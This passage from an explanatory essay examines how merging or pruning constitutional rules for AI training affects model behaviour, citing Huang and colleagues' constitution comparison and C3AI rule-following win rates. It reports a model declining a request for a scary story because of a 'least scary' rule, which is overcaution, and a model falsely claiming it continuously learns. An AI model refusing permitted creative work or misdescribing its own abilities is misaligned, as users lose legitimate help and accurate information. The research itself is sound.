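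In Mahajan's audit, moving the exclusion line from half a standard deviation below the mean to two standard deviations below it cut the share of people excluded on education from 31.8 to 1.6 per cent, but the order of the clusters stayed the same. The order is therefore a safer finding than any of the percentages.

Running the merge repeatedly identifies unstable merges, which are not always the wrong ones. It will miss a wrong merge that happens every time, as when all the embedding models place a statement next to its opposite and the two merge in all 20 runs.

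### Training with and without the merge

The most direct test is to train two models, one on the merged rules and one on the originals, and compare what they do. Huang and colleagues used this design in 2023 to compare the public constitution with Anthropic's own. They kept the training data, number of steps and random seeds the same, so the two models differed only in their rules. Nobody seems to have used this design to test a merge.

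Merging three statements into one changes their wording and also cuts their combined share of the random draws, so either change could cause a difference in behaviour. To test the wording alone, the developer should give the three originals the same combined weight as the single merged rule. The developer also needs questions where the originals and the merged rule call for different answers, because general tests may not detect the difference. Huang and colleagues found that only about half of the ideas in their two constitutions overlapped, yet the models scored 72.3 and 72.4 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, and human raters found them about equally helpful.

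Specific questions revealed differences between the models trained on the two constitutions. The public constitution includes the rule "Choose the response that is least scary", and Anthropic's has no such rule. When the researchers asked for "a very scary story about death", the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's began a story about a girl alone in a house at night. Whoever proposed the rule may only have wanted a chatbot that doesn't frighten people, and adding "unless the user asks for it" to the rule would have allowed the story.

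This is one exchange, from prompts the researchers wrote to draw out differences. The refusal also mentioned violence, which other public rules discourage, so "least scary" may not be its only cause.

A second exchange shows how the form of a rule can change its effect. One public rule favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the model trained on the public rules answered "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously learning and improving. The other model said it could not learn from new experiences. A contributor who wanted an AI to learn from its mistakes would gain nothing from one that only claims to. The rule rewards the claim because the feedback model sees only the text of the two answers.

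### Which rules do models follow?

A position can also survive every merge and still have little effect if the trained model doesn't follow the rule that contains it. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model followed each rule it was trained on. They trained a small model (8 billion parameters) on Anthropic's 58 rules and had it answer 300 prompts from a dataset about harmful requests. For each rule, a separate model of the same size chose between the trained model's answer and the original model's. A win rate of 50 per cent means training made no difference.

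| Rule | Win rate, trained on all 58 rules | Win rate, trained on 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid aggression | 63% | 63% |
| Be cautious with medical advice | 62% | 63% |
| Be friendly | 26% | 23% |
| Put humanity first | 25% | 24% |
| Average of all 58 | 46% | 46% |

The model did best on rules about avoiding something specific and worst on positive, abstract ones. There were exceptions in both directions, such as a positive rule about being helpful, honest and harmless, which reached 58 per cent. If the pattern holds more widely, models will tend to follow merged rules less well, because merging tends to replace specific requests with abstract ones. But the prompts probably explain part of the pattern, since a model that learns to refuse harmful requests will look more cautious and less friendly on those prompts. The models are also small and old, and with 300 prompts, each win rate has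 a margin of error of about six percentage points.

Kyrychenko and colleagues looked for rules that tended to favour the same answers and used the results to cut their list from 58 rules to 15. This method defines near-duplicates by their effect instead of their wording. The model trained on the short list did better on two of three safety tests and slightly worse on the third, which supports the view that a rule set can lose a lot of repetition without harm.

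The rule about medical caution wasn't among the 15. The model that never trained on it followed it as well as the model that did, presumably because it learned the same behaviour from other cautious rules. So losing a rule may not matter when the remaining rules encourage the same behaviour. But they would be unlikely to replace an exception for people who cannot see a doctor, because that exception calls for less caution.

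A model that follows a rule well may still not give people the answers they prefer. Before training, Kyrychenko and colleagues checked how often each of 185 candidate rules matched people's preferences in existing datasets. The average was 57.8 per cent. Medical caution, one of the rules the trained models followed best, matched them 51.3 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance.
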